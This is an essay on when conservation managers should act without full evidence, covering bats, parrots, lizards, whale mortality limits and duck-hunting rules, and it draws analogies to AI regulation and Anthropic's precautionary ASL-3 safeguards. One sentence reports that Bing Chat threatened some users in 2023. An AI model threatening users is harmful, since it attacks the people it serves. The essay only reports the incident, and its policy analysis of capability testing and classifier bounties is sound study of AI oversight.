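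In March 2010 the team reviewed an analysis showing that the parrot would die out in the wild within three to five years. The team decided to enlarge the captive flock, and within a day people had begun the most urgent steps, including capturing two young birds. An action plan followed within three weeks. State ministers endorsed the plan, and the federal government added money. During the next breeding season the team took in another 21 juveniles.

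Martin and colleagues attribute the difference between the two cases to authority, not data. They divide a decision into seven steps, from gathering information to ending or updating a policy. For both species, researchers delivered the facts and recommended action. For the bat, nobody then turned the recommendations into a plan and carried it out in time. The people who knew most about the bat had no power to act, and the officials who did worked in a large department where nobody had to answer for delay. The parrot's recovery plan, unlike the bat's, also set out how people should respond to monitoring results.

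This is persuasive but incomplete. The authors, including Lumsden, wrote partly from their own experience of the two cases. The minister always had the authority to order a capture, but his statutory advisers did not recommend one because they wanted evidence that would take longer to collect than the bats had left.

The comparison also makes the parrot team look better than it should. By 2009 there were around 170 parrots in captivity, so the team was expanding a programme that worked, whereas the bat's managers would have had to create one. The parrot team had also spent eleven months on its analysis before it acted within a day. Martin told Mongabay that the bat would have had a captive programme much earlier if it had looked like a panda. The paper acknowledges that it cannot separate the effect of leadership from that of public affection.

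Martin and colleagues also accept that the bat may have been lost whatever anyone did, and that doing nothing may have been the right choice, given the low odds of success and the other species that needed the money. But they object that nobody openly made that choice.

Acting quickly kept the parrot from going extinct, but the species is still at risk. Only 17 birds returned to the breeding grounds in 2016. Tasmania's environment department reported 91 returning birds in 2024 and 86 in 2025 (NRE Tas, *Latest OBP Updates for 2025*, 2025). The 2025 count was about half the number that staff had expected to migrate that year. About 165 birds left the breeding grounds after the following season (NRM South, *2025-26 Orange-bellied Parrot Recovery project update*, 2026).

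Population models in *How Many Deaths Are Too Many?* (Stojanovic and Bussolini, 2026) suggest that numbers would collapse without the yearly release of captive-bred birds. With up to 20 extra deaths a year, the modelled population always shrank. About 80% of young wild birds die each year, and managers do not know enough to reduce that. Bird flu is a new danger, and the Tasmanian Government began vaccinating about 350 parrots against it in September 2026 (Tasmanian Government, 2026).

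### The lizards of Christmas Island

In August 2009, the month the pipistrelle was last heard, staff on the same island began catching lizards to rescue four native species that had collapsed. *Somewhat saved* (Andrew, Cogger and colleagues, 2018) explains why the rescue started late. Few people were monitoring the lizards, so nobody saw how bad the decline was until it was far advanced. Managers then hoped that a campaign against the crazy ants would help. The legal process was even slower, and the government listed the forest skink as threatened only months before the last one died.

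Staff caught 64 blue-tailed skinks, 43 Lister's geckos and three forest skinks, according to Island Conservation (2026), a charity that works against invasive species. All three forest skinks were female, and the last died in 2014. Nobody could find a coastal skink, although that species survives on other islands.

The skinks and geckos bred well in captivity. The Australian Department of Agriculture's *Critically endangered reptiles return to the wild* (2026) reports that more than 500 blue-tailed skinks went to Horsburgh Island, in the Cocos (Keeling) Islands, in June 2026. The geckos should follow by 2028.

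Andrew and colleagues had thought that the animals could not return to the wild until someone identified and controlled the main threats. The department now blames mostly the wolf snake, which nobody has cleared from Christmas Island, so managers took the skinks to a safer island instead. They had caught the animals without knowing the cause of the decline, and captivity gave them seventeen years to look for the cause or a way around it.

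### How long to survey before acting

These rescues illustrate the case for acting quickly, but a few striking examples aren't enough to determine how long managers should typically wait. Other researchers have tried to calculate it.

Grantham, Wilson and colleagues (2009), in *Delaying conservation actions for improved knowledge*, used the Protea Atlas, a database of South African flowering shrubs that took a decade to compile. They simulated planners who surveyed for different lengths of time before choosing which land to protect, while habitat kept disappearing. Planners who waited more than about two years lost species, because habitat loss far outweighed the benefit of better information. Detailed surveys did little better than crude habitat maps.

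*Timing of Protection of Critical Habitat Matters* (Martin, Camaclang and colleagues, 2017) uses the same reasoning to set a deadline. By 2015, Canadian officials had legally identified the critical habitat of only 13% of listed species. For one listed species, a sea snail called the northern abalone, the paper's model gives the latest date when habitat protection can begin and still keep the risk of extinction acceptable. The Wildlife Society's *When learning ends and action begins* describes a related model for abalone and koalas, which allows less time for learning where threats are high and more where habitat is disappearing slowly.

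Sometimes a long delay is best. *Waiting can be an optimal conservation strategy, even in a crisis discipline* examined forest restoration in South Australia and Paraguay, where bird species face extinction over time because people have already cleared so much of their habitat. The best plans put off much of the spending for a long time, and they saved more species in less time than spending everything at once. The delay helped because managers could use it to earn interest on the money, train staff or do research, according to the University of Queensland's account of the study.

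Learning also competes with action for money. In *Value of information*, Grantham notes that monitoring often takes 10% or more of conservation budgets in developed countries. He describes a tool that Bennett and colleagues published in 2018 for dividing a limited budget between learning and action. They tried it on two invented cases. In one, an agency with outdated surveys must decide which landowners to sign up for 20-year agreements. In the other, an agency can spend its money studying the extinction risk of many poorly known species or protecting them.

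All of these calculations compare how quickly waiting improves the decision with how quickly it worsens the outcome. The pipistrelle's managers had a good estimate of how quickly the outcome would worsen, because the 2005 projection of extinction by 2008 was off by only about a year.

### Waiting for a test of an AI model

In the earlier example, the AI regulator faced a model with a 20% chance of giving attackers serious help. The regulator expected to lose 20 points under light rules, 10 under strict rules and 2 with a perfect test. The test was worth 8 points if the result arrived immediately.

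Suppose the test takes time, the developer will replace the model after 18 months, and losses build up evenly until then. Over the 18 months, light rules add 18 points of loss compared with knowing the truth, or one point a month. A perfect test worth 8 points therefore justifies at most eight months of waiting under light rules. If the result takes longer, the regulator would have done better to impose strict rules at the start and skip the test.

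The answer changes if strict rules apply during the wait. Over the 18 months, the regulator does only 8 points worse under strict rules than it would if it knew the truth, or about 0.44 points a month. The test loses value as time passes, but the regulator never does worse than it would with strict rules and no test.

| Months until the result | Gain if light rules apply meanwhile | Gain if strict rules apply meanwhile |
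|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 8 |
| 3 | 5 | 6.7 |
| 6 | 2 | 5.3 |
| 9 | −1 | 4 |
| 12 | −4 | 2.7 |
| 18 | −10 | 0 |

The gap widens if an attack would cause a loss of 1,000 instead of 100. The same test then justifies only about three weeks of waiting under light rules, and the column for strict rules stays the same.

The result does not always favour strict rules. A regulator who puts the chance of serious help at 5% would choose light rules if no test were available, and can keep them for as long as the test takes. If strict rules applied during the test, that regulator should wait no more than about eight and a half months. In either case, it makes sense to use the rules during the wait that the regulator would choose if no test result were coming. Fisheries managers do something similar when they set interim catch limits.

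The rule in force during a test also affects how soon the result comes. A developer under strict rules bears a burden every month and so has a reason to finish the test quickly, but under light rules the developer loses nothing by delay because the public bears the risk. Leaving the pipistrelles in the forest during the mainland trial was like waiting under light rules. Catching them first would have cost money, but the trial could then have taken as long as it needed.

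### The argument over evidence-based AI policy

Since 2024 people have argued about how much evidence governments should have before they regulate AI. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed the safety bill SB 1047 that year, saying that policy had to rest on empirical evidence and science. Rishi Bommasani and sixteen other researchers argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* that risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt highly committal policies. Martin Casado, an investor at Andreessen Horowitz, wanted to know first how much risk AI adds beyond that of existing computer systems. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI Snake Oil* that no one can meaningfully estimate the probability of a catastrophe from highly capable AI, because there are no past cases to check the estimates against.

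Much of this is right, since the eight-month answer above depends entirely on a 20% probability that I could have set at 2%, and a law based on an invented number may do harm without any benefit. But a regulator who leaves light rules in place is also assuming a probability, one low enough to make those rules the better choice, so without past cases neither option is neutral.

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) reply by separating substantive rules from process rules. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, much as a ban on an ingredient limits what may go into food. Process rules govern how developers go about it, and the equivalent for food is a nutrition label. They accept that poor understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules, because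 these produce the missing evidence.

Their proposals include registering frontier models with the government, reporting internal risk assessments, paying independent assessors, documenting shutdown procedures, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. Without such duties, they argue, much of the evidence will never appear. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Lawyers also advise firms not to write down the dangers of their products, because the documents can lose them a lawsuit. In the example, the eight months may run out before anyone starts a test.

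Casper and colleagues are less convincing about motives. They compare calls for more evidence with the tobacco industry's tactics, and point out that five of the article's seventeen authors had industry ties that it did not disclose. Those ties are a reason to read the article carefully, but they don't show whether costly laws should have to meet a high standard of evidence.

The two sides are closer than the rhetoric suggests. Bommasani and his co-authors also call for a registry, evaluations and incident reporting, although Casper and colleagues complain that these proposals give regulators no particular role. The two groups still disagree mostly about whether compulsory disclosure is cheap and whether it would lead to heavier rules. On cost, Casper and colleagues say that developers have already promised to do many of these things. But their clearest example of a negligible burden is registration,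 and an independent assessment of every frontier model would cost more than that. They argue more convincingly that heavier rules would follow only if lawmakers found the new evidence persuasive.

The pipistrelle case raises a different objection. Officials monitored the bat intensively from 2004 onwards, and the data showed clearly how fast they were losing it. Martin and colleagues warn that monitoring without an intention to choose between actions "will only document extinction". Reporting rules for AI could fail in the same way if nobody who reads the reports has both the power to act on them and a trigger for action agreed beforehand.

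### Irreversible harm and rules that outlast their reasons

AI regulators have no equivalent of the bat count. They can track what models are able to do, but this doesn't measure harm, and no survey shows how much safety is left. Without a measured rate of loss, they cannot calculate a latest safe date as the abalone researchers did. They can only ask how much would have to be lost each month before a given delay stopped being worthwhile.

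Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, think that by the time people understand AI's effects, it may be too late to intervene effectively. They compare AI with a pandemic, where border closures do the most good early, when officials know least, and may do little once the disease has spread. If AI harms spread like that, waiting for strong evidence before acting strongly would delay the strongest measures until they do less good. The analogy fits an open-weight model, which nobody can recall after its release, better than a model that a company runs on its own computers and can withdraw.

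Mistaken interventions can also do more harm in AI than in conservation. If captive breeding of the pipistrelle had failed, Australia would have lost A$4.9 million and some bats that its advisers already expected to lose. A mistaken rule for a general-purpose model could deprive many people of something useful, and it might stay in force long after its flaws were widely known.

How long a rule lasts depends a good deal on its legal form. Kolt and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act will be difficult to amend, although officials can change parts of it through standards, a code of practice and secondary legislation. An American executive order of October 2023, which required some developers to report to the government, lasted fifteen months before President Trump revoked it. The frameworks Kolt and colleagues reviewed have ways to change, but none specifies what information would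 prompt a change.

Suppose that in the worked example, strict rules have an even chance of staying in place after a clean test. This lock-in risk halves the gain from having them during the wait, so a result after three months is worth 3.3 points instead of 6.7. Light rules, at 5 points, are then the better way to wait. If the test takes longer than about five months, strict rules are better again, despite the risk that nobody will lift them.

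Governments can also fail to tighten rules, as the pipistrelle's managers failed to act in time. If the chance of serious help is 20%, a one-in-four risk of not tightening after a bad result means a loss of up to 4.5 points, while the same risk of not loosening after a clean result means a loss of up to 2. For someone who puts that chance at 2%, the losses are about 0.5 and 2.5. That person has good reason to fear bad laws more than late ones. Evidence about the model might change this, but better arguments about repeal won't.

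## Setting limits when data are poor

While waiting for evidence, a regulator can write a rule that sets a low limit when data are poor and raises it as they improve, rather than choosing between a strict rule and a light one. American officials have used such a rule since 1994 to decide how many whales, dolphins and seals people may kill by accident, mostly in fishing gear.

Before then, officials waited until they could show that a population had declined. *Potential Biological Removal Levels*, by NOAA Fisheries, the federal agency that manages most marine mammals, gives the example of dolphins that drowned in tuna nets in the eastern tropical Pacific. In the 1960s and 1970s, experts needed 17 years to collect enough data to show that tuna fishing had depleted the dolphins.

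### A limit that depends on the survey

In 1994 Congress added a limit to the Marine Mammal Protection Act. The potential biological removal, or PBR, is the largest number of animals that people may remove each year, on top of natural deaths, while the population still reaches or keeps a healthy size. Officials calculate it by multiplying three numbers:

PBR = *N*min × ½*R*max × *F*r

- *N*min is a cautious minimum estimate of the population.
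- *R*max is the fastest rate at which the population could grow if it were small. Scientists can seldom measure this, so they often borrow a value from similar species.
- *F*r is a recovery factor between 0.1 and 1, lower for populations in more danger.

The middle term comes from a simple model in which a population's growth rate falls steadily as the animals fill their habitat. The population adds the most animals each year when it is half as large as the habitat can support, and at that size it grows at half its maximum rate. If people remove exactly that many animals each year, the population stays the same size. With a perfect count and a recovery factor of 0.5, the population would settle at three-quarters of what the habitat can support.

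The data enter through the minimum estimate. Officials use the 20th percentile of the survey result, a number that the true population exceeds with about 80% probability. For a survey estimate *N* this is

*N*min = *N* / exp(0.842 √ln(1 + CV²))

where CV, the coefficient of variation, is the standard error divided by the estimate. Suppose a survey finds 1,000 whales, the maximum growth rate is 0.04 and the recovery factor is 0.5. The limit is then 1% of the minimum estimate.

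| Coefficient of variation | Minimum estimate | Deaths allowed per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (very poor survey) | 553 | 5.5 |
| 0.5 (poor survey) | 672 | 6.7 |
| 0.2 (good survey) | 846 | 8.5 |
| 0 (perfect count) | 1,000 | 10 |

All four surveys have the same best estimate. The limit differs only because the surveys are more or less precise.

### Testing the rule on simulated whales

Scientists chose the 20th percentile by testing it. Wade's *Calculating Limits to the Allowable Human-Caused Mortality of Cetaceans and Pinnipeds* (1998) simulated populations of whales, dolphins, seals and sea lions in which people killed exactly as many animals as the formula allowed. At least 95% of the populations that started at the size where they add the most animals had to be at or above that size 20 years later, and at least 95% of those that started at 30% of what their habitat could support had to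 reach that same size within 100 years. A minimum population estimate at roughly the 20th percentile met both requirements.

Wade then repeated the simulations with plausible biases in the data. A survey's margin of error shows how much the count would vary between repeat surveys, but not whether every count is too high, for example because scientists have misjudged how many animals they miss. With a recovery factor of 0.5, the simulated populations passed both tests despite the biases.

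The recovery factor also has to allow for error in the estimate of how many animals people are killing, because the formula has no separate term for it. If observers miss half the deaths, a fishery that seems to be at the limit is killing twice that many animals. A factor of 0.5 allows for that error, but not for observers missing three-quarters of the deaths.

Someone still had to decide that 95% was safe enough and that a century was an acceptable time for a depleted population to recover, because simulation could not settle those questions. Wade also showed how to calculate limits for other goals.

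### When people exceed the limit

Exceeding the limit does not stop the fishing. According to the Federal Register (2026), a population becomes a "strategic stock" if people directly kill more animals than the PBR. For a strategic stock caught up in a fishery that often or occasionally kills marine mammals, the U.S. Code then sets a timetable:

1. Within 30 days of the final population assessment, officials appoint a team that includes fishers, scientists, state officials and environmental groups.
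2. The team has six months to agree on a plan. If it fails, officials must write one themselves.
3. Officials have 60 days to publish the plan with proposed rules, and the public has up to 90 days to comment.
4. Officials have another 60 days to issue the final plan.
5. The plan must aim to bring deaths below the limit within six months of taking effect.

If everyone uses all the time allowed, the process takes about 14 months to produce a plan and 20 to bring deaths down. When deaths are causing immediate and significant harm to a population, officials must issue emergency rules, which last up to 180 days and can be extended for up to 90 more.

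The system has worked badly for the North Atlantic right whale. Fishing gear entangles and kills these whales, and the plan to prevent this dates from 1997 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). About 380 remain (ABC News, *Senate appears unlikely to vote on Trump-backed moratorium*, 2026). *Suggested Guidelines for Recovery Factors for Endangered Marine Mammals* (Taylor, Scott and colleagues, 2003) reviewed the guidelines when the default recovery factor for endangered species was 0.1. With that factor and a growth rate of 0.04, the limit for 380 whales is at most 0.76 deaths a year, or about three every four years. In 2021 federal officials projected that lobster and crab fishing alone could kill nearly three a year in the near future.

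Congress responded in December 2022 by declaring that the existing lobster and Jonah crab rules would count as sufficient until the end of 2028. The limit did not change, but for six years exceeding it would not force officials to tighten those rules. NOAA Fisheries has since begun asking for ideas on the new rules, which must be in place by the end of 2028. In September 2026 the House of Representatives voted to block new fishing rules for right whales through 2035, although the Senate seems unlikely to take up the bill.

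Elected politicians can therefore decide that a fishery matters more than the whales, even when a formula shows that it is killing too many of them. The formula at least makes this a public decision, whereas in the pipistrelle case nobody openly chose to let the bat go extinct.

### Who has to prove what

The 1994 formula shifted the burden of proof. Officials previously had to prove a decline before acting, so a poor survey helped the fishery avoid restrictions. Under the formula, a poor survey lowers the fishery's limit, which gives people who want a higher limit a reason to pay for better data.

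A better survey could lower the fishery's limit instead of raising it, because the new estimate may be lower than the old one. In the example above, replacing the poor survey with a good one raises the limit only if the new estimate exceeds about 794 whales. If the poor survey was unbiased, the chance of that is roughly two in three.

A better count of right whales would do little for the fishery, because even a perfect count of 380 gives a limit of 0.76. Better data on deaths may help more. In a November 2026 letter, Maine's Department of Marine Resources told the state's senators that the moratorium was "no longer considered essential", citing improvements in federal data collection and in the analysis of whale deaths. ABC News reports that several fishing trade groups agreed, though a lobster fishers' union wanted to keep the option open. One letter is weak evidence, but the designers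 of such a rule would hope for this response.

People who dislike a limit can also try to change the formula, which may be cheaper than a survey. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Discussion Draft* (2025), a bill from Representative Nick Begich of Alaska, would remove the recovery factor. That would double the limit in the example to 13.4 deaths a year for the poor survey and raise the limit tenfold for an endangered species with a factor of 0.1. The bill would also declare the limit "unknown" wherever survey data are inadequate to estimate the whole population. Deaths cannot be shown to exceed an unknown limit, so a fishery that feared a strict limit would be better off without adequate survey data.

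The draft bill blames officials for applying "subjective factors, including the 'precautionary principle'", instead of the best available data. The Alaska Department of Fish and Game (2025) also wants robust data collection and analysis before officials impose restrictions. This criticism has some basis, because the recovery factor is partly a judgment and the growth rate often comes from other species. But removing the factor also removes the allowance for bias, which was useful in Wade's simulations. According to *Panel to debate overhaul of marine mammal law*, an E&E News article, the bill could pass the House but had little chance in the Senate.

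The Endangered Species Act also requires officials to use the best scientific and commercial data available when they decide whether to list a species. They cannot put off a decision until the data are good, but the standard is not necessarily precautionary, because it does not say which way to lean when the data are poor. A species that nobody has counted properly may have too little evidence behind it to be listed, so the burden of proof falls mostly on the people who want to protect it.

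In 2023 a federal appeals court applied similar reasoning to right whales in a case that Maine lobstermen brought. It ruled that when officials judge whether a fishery endangers a species under this Act, they may not settle doubts in the species' favour by assuming the worst case. Right whales still get the benefit of the doubt under the other American law.

| Rule | What follows from poor data | Who gains most from better data |
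|---|---|---|
| Prove a decline first | No action | People who want protection |
| PBR | A lower limit | People who want to catch more fish |
| "Best available" data for listing | A decision either way, often not to list | Mostly people who want protection |
| 2025 House draft | No limit | People who want protection |

### When an AI company cannot rule out a danger

The closest AI counterpart to PBR is a rule that treats a dangerous capability as present until tests rule it out. Anthropic applied such a rule in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. The company's policy requires stricter safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), for a model that reaches one of its capability thresholds, which concerns help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections* explains that the safeguards are also required if the company has not yet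 determined that the model is "sufficiently far below" the threshold.

Anthropic had concluded that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need the safeguards. Claude Opus 4 did clearly better on the key tests. Anthropic said it had not determined that the new model crossed the threshold but "could not rule out" that it needed the safeguards, so it turned them on as a precaution.

Some of the safeguards were classifiers, smaller systems that check users' requests and the model's answers in real time and block a narrow range of content about these weapons. Anthropic also offered rewards to people who found ways past the classifiers. More than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data could leave the company's secure systems, protected the model's parameters from theft. The company said it might remove or adjust the safeguards if it later concluded that the model was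 below the threshold.

A reader of *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, asked how treating a model as having reached the threshold differs from the model having reached it. The safeguards are the same in both cases. However, Anthropic needs evidence of danger to say that a model has reached the threshold, while it can switch on safeguards as a precaution if it only lacks convincing evidence of safety.

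### From a test result to a limit

Anthropic's rule has only two settings, whereas the whale limit changes gradually with the quality of the survey. "Could not rule out" also has no agreed meaning, so it could describe a model with a 1% chance of being dangerous or one with a 40% chance.

A regulator could try to write a formula like the one for whales. Suppose testers ask a model to complete a dangerous task *n* times and it fails every time. The regulator's cautious estimate could be the highest success rate that would still produce this result 20% of the time, which is 1 − 0.2^(1/*n*). That estimate is about 15% after 10 failures, 3% after 50 and 0.8% after 200. If the rules loosened once the estimate fell below an agreed level, a developer that wanted lighter rules would have a reason to pay for more tests.

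This formula accounts for the number of attempts but not their quality. In the hacking test that Barnett and Thiergart cite, better tools and instructions raised the model's success rate about fourteenfold, and many more attempts with the poor tools would not have revealed this. The 0.5 in Wade's formula protects against biases that biologists think plausible for whale surveys. Nobody knows what the factor should be for AI tests, and a value based on this one case would be a guess.

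Cheap tests are a bigger problem in AI than in whale surveys. A cheap whale survey has a wide margin of error, which lowers the limit on whale deaths under the potential biological removal (PBR) formula. But a model will probably fail a cheap capability test, and that result looks reassuring. A regulator who copied PBR could therefore reward developers for poor testing. To avoid this, the regulator would have to judge the effort behind each test, for example by asking whether the testers had as much time, money and skill as a serious attacker.

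Independent review would help. Scientists outside the agency advise on population assessments for marine mammals, the public can comment on drafts, and many fishing vessels must carry an observer if officials ask. Anthropic made its own threshold decision in May 2025, under a policy it had written itself.

No one can yet tune an AI formula by simulation, as Wade did, either. Biologists have a workable model of how a whale population grows and shrinks, so they could run the rule for a simulated century and count the failures. Nobody has a comparable model of how an AI capability leads to attacks, or an agreed goal like recovery within 100 years. Researchers could do part of the job by training hidden skills into models and asking testers who don't know about them to find them, then using the share missed to estimate the testers' miss rate. This only works for skills that researchers know how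 to teach, and each new generation of models might need a new estimate.

### The cost-benefit objection

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has long argued that a strict precautionary principle gives no guidance. Acting and not acting both carry risks, so a principle that forbids taking any risk forbids both. He thinks governments should weigh the costs and benefits of each option, although he accepts extra caution against catastrophes.

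The objection applies to both of the rules above. The PBR formula has no term for the income of fishers. The law requires officials to consider a fishery's economics in the long-term goal of bringing deaths close to zero, but does not require this for the six-month goal of getting deaths below the limit.

Precaution in AI burdens users too. Anthropic acknowledged that its classifiers might occasionally block legitimate requests, and said that they used a moderate amount of extra computing power. A biologist whose harmless question is blocked can't join a team to address it, as fishers can when a limit is exceeded. Precaution can also cause a larger loss than the one it is expected to prevent. For Anna, the official in the earlier example who put the chance of serious help at 2%, strict rules mean losing 10 to prevent an expected loss of 2, even though nobody can rule the danger out.

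One reply is that careful cost-benefit analysis often recommends caution too. Suppose that overestimating a population by one whale does four times as much harm as underestimating it by one. An analyst who wanted to minimise expected harm would then use the 20th percentile, as officials do. In general, the best percentile is the harm from an underestimate divided by the sum of the two harms, here 1/(1 + 4). People who think the limit is too strict can argue that the four-to-one ratio should be lower, which is more useful than arguing about whether to be precautionary.

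This reply doesn't justify the whole formula. With the poor survey, a recovery factor of 0.5 has the same effect as basing the limit on 336 whales. If the factor were only for the survey's margin of error, an overestimate would have to be about 95 times as bad as an underestimate to justify it, so most of the justification for the factor has to come from the risk of bias.

Supporters of precaution can also lower its cost by narrowing the safeguards. Anthropic, for example, did not try to stop the model from giving out single, widely available facts such as the chemical formula for sarin. Suppose that narrow safeguards cost 1 instead of 10 but prevent only half of a loss of 100. They are then worth having if the chance of danger is above 2% (1 divided by 50), compared with 10% for the strict rules, so Anna would now be undecided.

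Precaution also gives the developer a reason to test, but only if an affordable test could show that the model is safe. If no such test exists, a precautionary rule becomes a permanent restriction, and its benefits have to be large enough to justify that.

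## How adaptive management works: setting duck-hunting rules in the United States

The formula for accidental whale deaths gives a higher limit when a survey is more precise, but using it doesn't show why a population grows or shrinks. In adaptive management, people try to find that out while they go on making decisions.

The idea comes from two books. The Canadian ecologist C. S. Holling edited *Adaptive Environmental Assessment and Management* (1978), which criticised the habit of studying a project once, before approving it, and then assuming the study was right. Holling and his co-authors expected surprises and wanted policies that people could change in response. In *Adaptive Management of Renewable Resources* (1986), the fisheries scientist Carl Walters expressed the idea mathematically. He asked when a manager should deliberately vary the harvest, accepting a smaller catch now to learn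 how the stock responds.

The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service adopted Walters's approach for duck hunting in 1995. A working group of American and Canadian officials had spent three years preparing it with the councils that represent the four flyways, the broad routes along which ducks migrate. The hunting season in the Mississippi and Central flyways, in the middle of the country, depends on one population, the mid-continent mallards.

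### The parts of the programme

Managers choose among only a few seasons. These are the current options for the Mississippi Flyway, with the share of adult male mallards that the agency expects hunters to shoot under each one:

| Season | Length | Ducks per hunter per day | Of which mallards | Adult male mallards shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | none | 0 | 0 | 0.9% |
| Restrictive | 30 days | 3 | 2 | 5.5% |
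| Moderate | 45 days | 6 | 4 | 9.4% |
| Liberal | 60 days | 6 | 4 | 11.1% |

Some ducks are still shot under the closed season because Canadians hunt the same birds. The agency dropped a fifth option, a very restrictive season, in 2003 at the flyway councils' request. It would have had nearly the same effect as the restrictive season, and managers expected to need it less than 5% of the time.

The rival explanations take the form of population models. Johnson, in *Adaptive Harvest Management 2003 Duck Hunting Season*, describes four, which combine two answers to each of two questions. One question is whether hunting deaths add to natural deaths. Call *S* the share of birds that survive the year, *K* the share that hunters kill, and *s*₀ the share that would survive without hunting. Then:

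- if hunting deaths are additive, *S* = *s*₀(1 − *K*)
- if they are compensatory, *S* = *s*₀ as long as *K* is no more than 1 − *s*₀, and *S* = 1 − *K* above that

In the compensatory model, hunters can kill a good many birds before survival falls at all.

Biologists estimated *s*₀, the survival rate in a year without hunting, separately for each model. For adult males it is 0.79 in the additive model and 0.65 in the compensatory one. The estimates can differ this much because the biologists fitted both models to records from years when people were hunting. Under a liberal season, *K* is about 14%, and the models give similar survival rates of 68% and 65%. Their predictions differ most for seasons with little or no hunting, where there is the least data.

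The other question is how much breeding slows down as mallards become more numerous. Each extra million mallards lowers the number of young females per adult female in the autumn by about 0.04 in the "weak" version and 0.11 in the "strong" version. In both versions, more ponds mean more young.

The best season depends on which model is right. If hunting deaths are compensatory, a liberal season is best however many ducks there are. The most cautious rules come from the model in which hunting deaths are additive and breeding slows only weakly as duck numbers grow.

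In 1995 all four models started with a weight of 25%.

The last part is a stated objective. In 2003 the objective was to maximize total harvest over the long run, but a harvested duck counted for less if managers expected the next year's population to be below 8.8 million, the population goal taken largely from an international waterfowl plan. By the 2025 season the agency had removed this penalty for mid-continent mallards.

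### Choose, predict, count, reweight

Every year the programme goes through the same four steps:

1. *Choose.* Managers pick the season that best meets the objective, given the latest counts and the current weights.
2. *Predict.* Each model gives a forecast of the breeding population after that season.
3. *Count.* Crews in aircraft count ducks and ponds in spring, and other crews recount some stretches from the ground to correct for the birds that the aircraft missed.
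4. *Reweight.* Managers raise the weight of models whose forecasts were close to the count and lower the weight of the others.

The reweighting uses Bayes' theorem. A model's new weight is its old weight multiplied by how probable the count was if that model is right, divided by the sum of the same products for all the models. If forecast errors follow a bell curve, that probability is proportional to

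exp(−(count − forecast)² / (2 × SE²))

where SE is the standard error of the forecast.

Suppose two models have equal weights. Model A predicts 7.5 million ducks and model B predicts 6.5 million, each with a standard error of 0.5 million. The crews count 6.6 million.

| | Forecast | Distance from count, in standard errors | exp(−distance²/2) | Old weight | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 7.5 million | 1.8 | 0.198 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
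| Model B | 6.5 million | 0.2 | 0.980 | 0.50 | 0.83 |

In this example, a single count raised model B's probability from 0.50 to about 0.83. Real duck forecasts are much less precise than the ones used here. Johnson puts their error at about 17%, or 1.2 million for a population of 7 million. With that standard error, the same count would raise model B's probability only from 0.50 to 0.57.

### Reading the decision table

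Managers don't argue about the season afresh each year. They calculate the best choice for every combination of ducks and ponds beforehand and look up the answer. This is part of the table for the 2025 season, which applies when the previous season was liberal:

| Mallards | 3 million ponds | 4 million | 5 million | 6 million | 7 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 million | Closed | Closed | Closed | Restrictive | Restrictive |
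| 4.5 million | Closed | Restrictive | Restrictive | Restrictive | Liberal |
| 5 million | Restrictive | Restrictive | Moderate | Liberal | Liberal |
| 5.5 million | Restrictive | Moderate | Liberal | Liberal | Liberal |
| 6 million or more | Liberal | Liberal | Liberal | Liberal | Liberal |

The 2024 count of 6.61 million mallards and 5.16 million ponds falls in the bottom row, so the 2025 season was liberal. With 5 million mallards and the same pond count, it would have been moderate.

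The agency fills in the table using stochastic dynamic programming. For each combination of ducks and ponds, a computer estimates the harvest under each season, the ducks and ponds that might remain a year later, and the harvest they could support from then on. It then picks the season with the largest expected total. A closed season in the table usually means that leaving the birds alone for a year would give hunters more ducks in the long run. It does not mean that mallards are in danger of dying out. In 2003 the agency agreed not to close the season when the count was above a set level, and it later revised that level.

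The calculation covers an endless future and assumes that ducks will keep responding to ponds and hunting as the models describe. In the Harvest Management Working Group's *2023 Annual Meeting Report*, the Atlantic Flyway's representatives say conditions are changing so fast that the outcomes managers expect are probably unrealistic even 30 years ahead. They want the calculation to give less weight to harvests in the distant future.

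### Setting the rules before the count

Originally managers counted the ducks in spring and set the rules for the coming autumn. They now make the decision about a year earlier. This was the timetable for the 2025 season:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| March to June 2024 | Crews counted ducks and ponds |
| August 2024 | The agency published the recommended season |
| October 2024 | Federal officials held their one regulatory meeting |
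| Winter 2024–25 | The agency proposed the limits and took public comments |
| Spring 2025 | The agency aimed to publish the final limits |
| September 2025 onwards | Hunting began |

When hunting began, the count was more than a year old, and the ducks had since been through another hunting season and another breeding season.

The old table could not cope with this because it assumed that managers knew how many ducks there were now. The agency rebuilt the calculation around what managers do know at the October meeting, which is the last count and the season that is about to start. Write *N* and *P* for the ducks and ponds in the last count, *b* for the season already set, and *a* for the season that managers are choosing. In simplified form, the table now solves

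*V*(*N*, *P*, *b*) = maxₐ E[*H*(*a*, *N*′, *P*′) + *V*(*N*′, *P*′, *a*)]

Here *N*′ and *P*′ are the numbers of ducks and ponds next spring, *H* is the harvest in the season whose rules are being set, and *V* is the total harvest from then on. Next spring's numbers aren't known yet, so E averages over everything that might happen to the ducks in the meantime.

This is why there are four versions of the mallard table, one for each possible previous season. The effect is easier to see with scaup, a diving duck with its own table. If the last count was 4.6 million scaup and the season already set is restrictive, the next one can be moderate. If the season already set is liberal, the next one must be restrictive, because hunters are about to take more of the birds in that count.

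Simulations suggested that the delay would make little difference to average long-run performance, but that average doesn't help much in an unusual year. After a drought in 2021, biologists in the Mississippi Flyway questioned whether a liberal season was right for 2022–23. Their representatives told the working group that nobody had defined which conditions would justify changing a season once it was set, or how to change it. Federal officials had indicated that the only change they would consider was closing the season completely.

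### What the managers learned

The main argument in 1995 was about whether hunting deaths add to natural deaths. This is how the weights moved:

| After the count of | Hunting deaths are additive | Breeding slows only weakly |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 (starting weights) | 50% | 50% |
| 1998 | 50% | 55% |
| 1999 | 56% | 85% |
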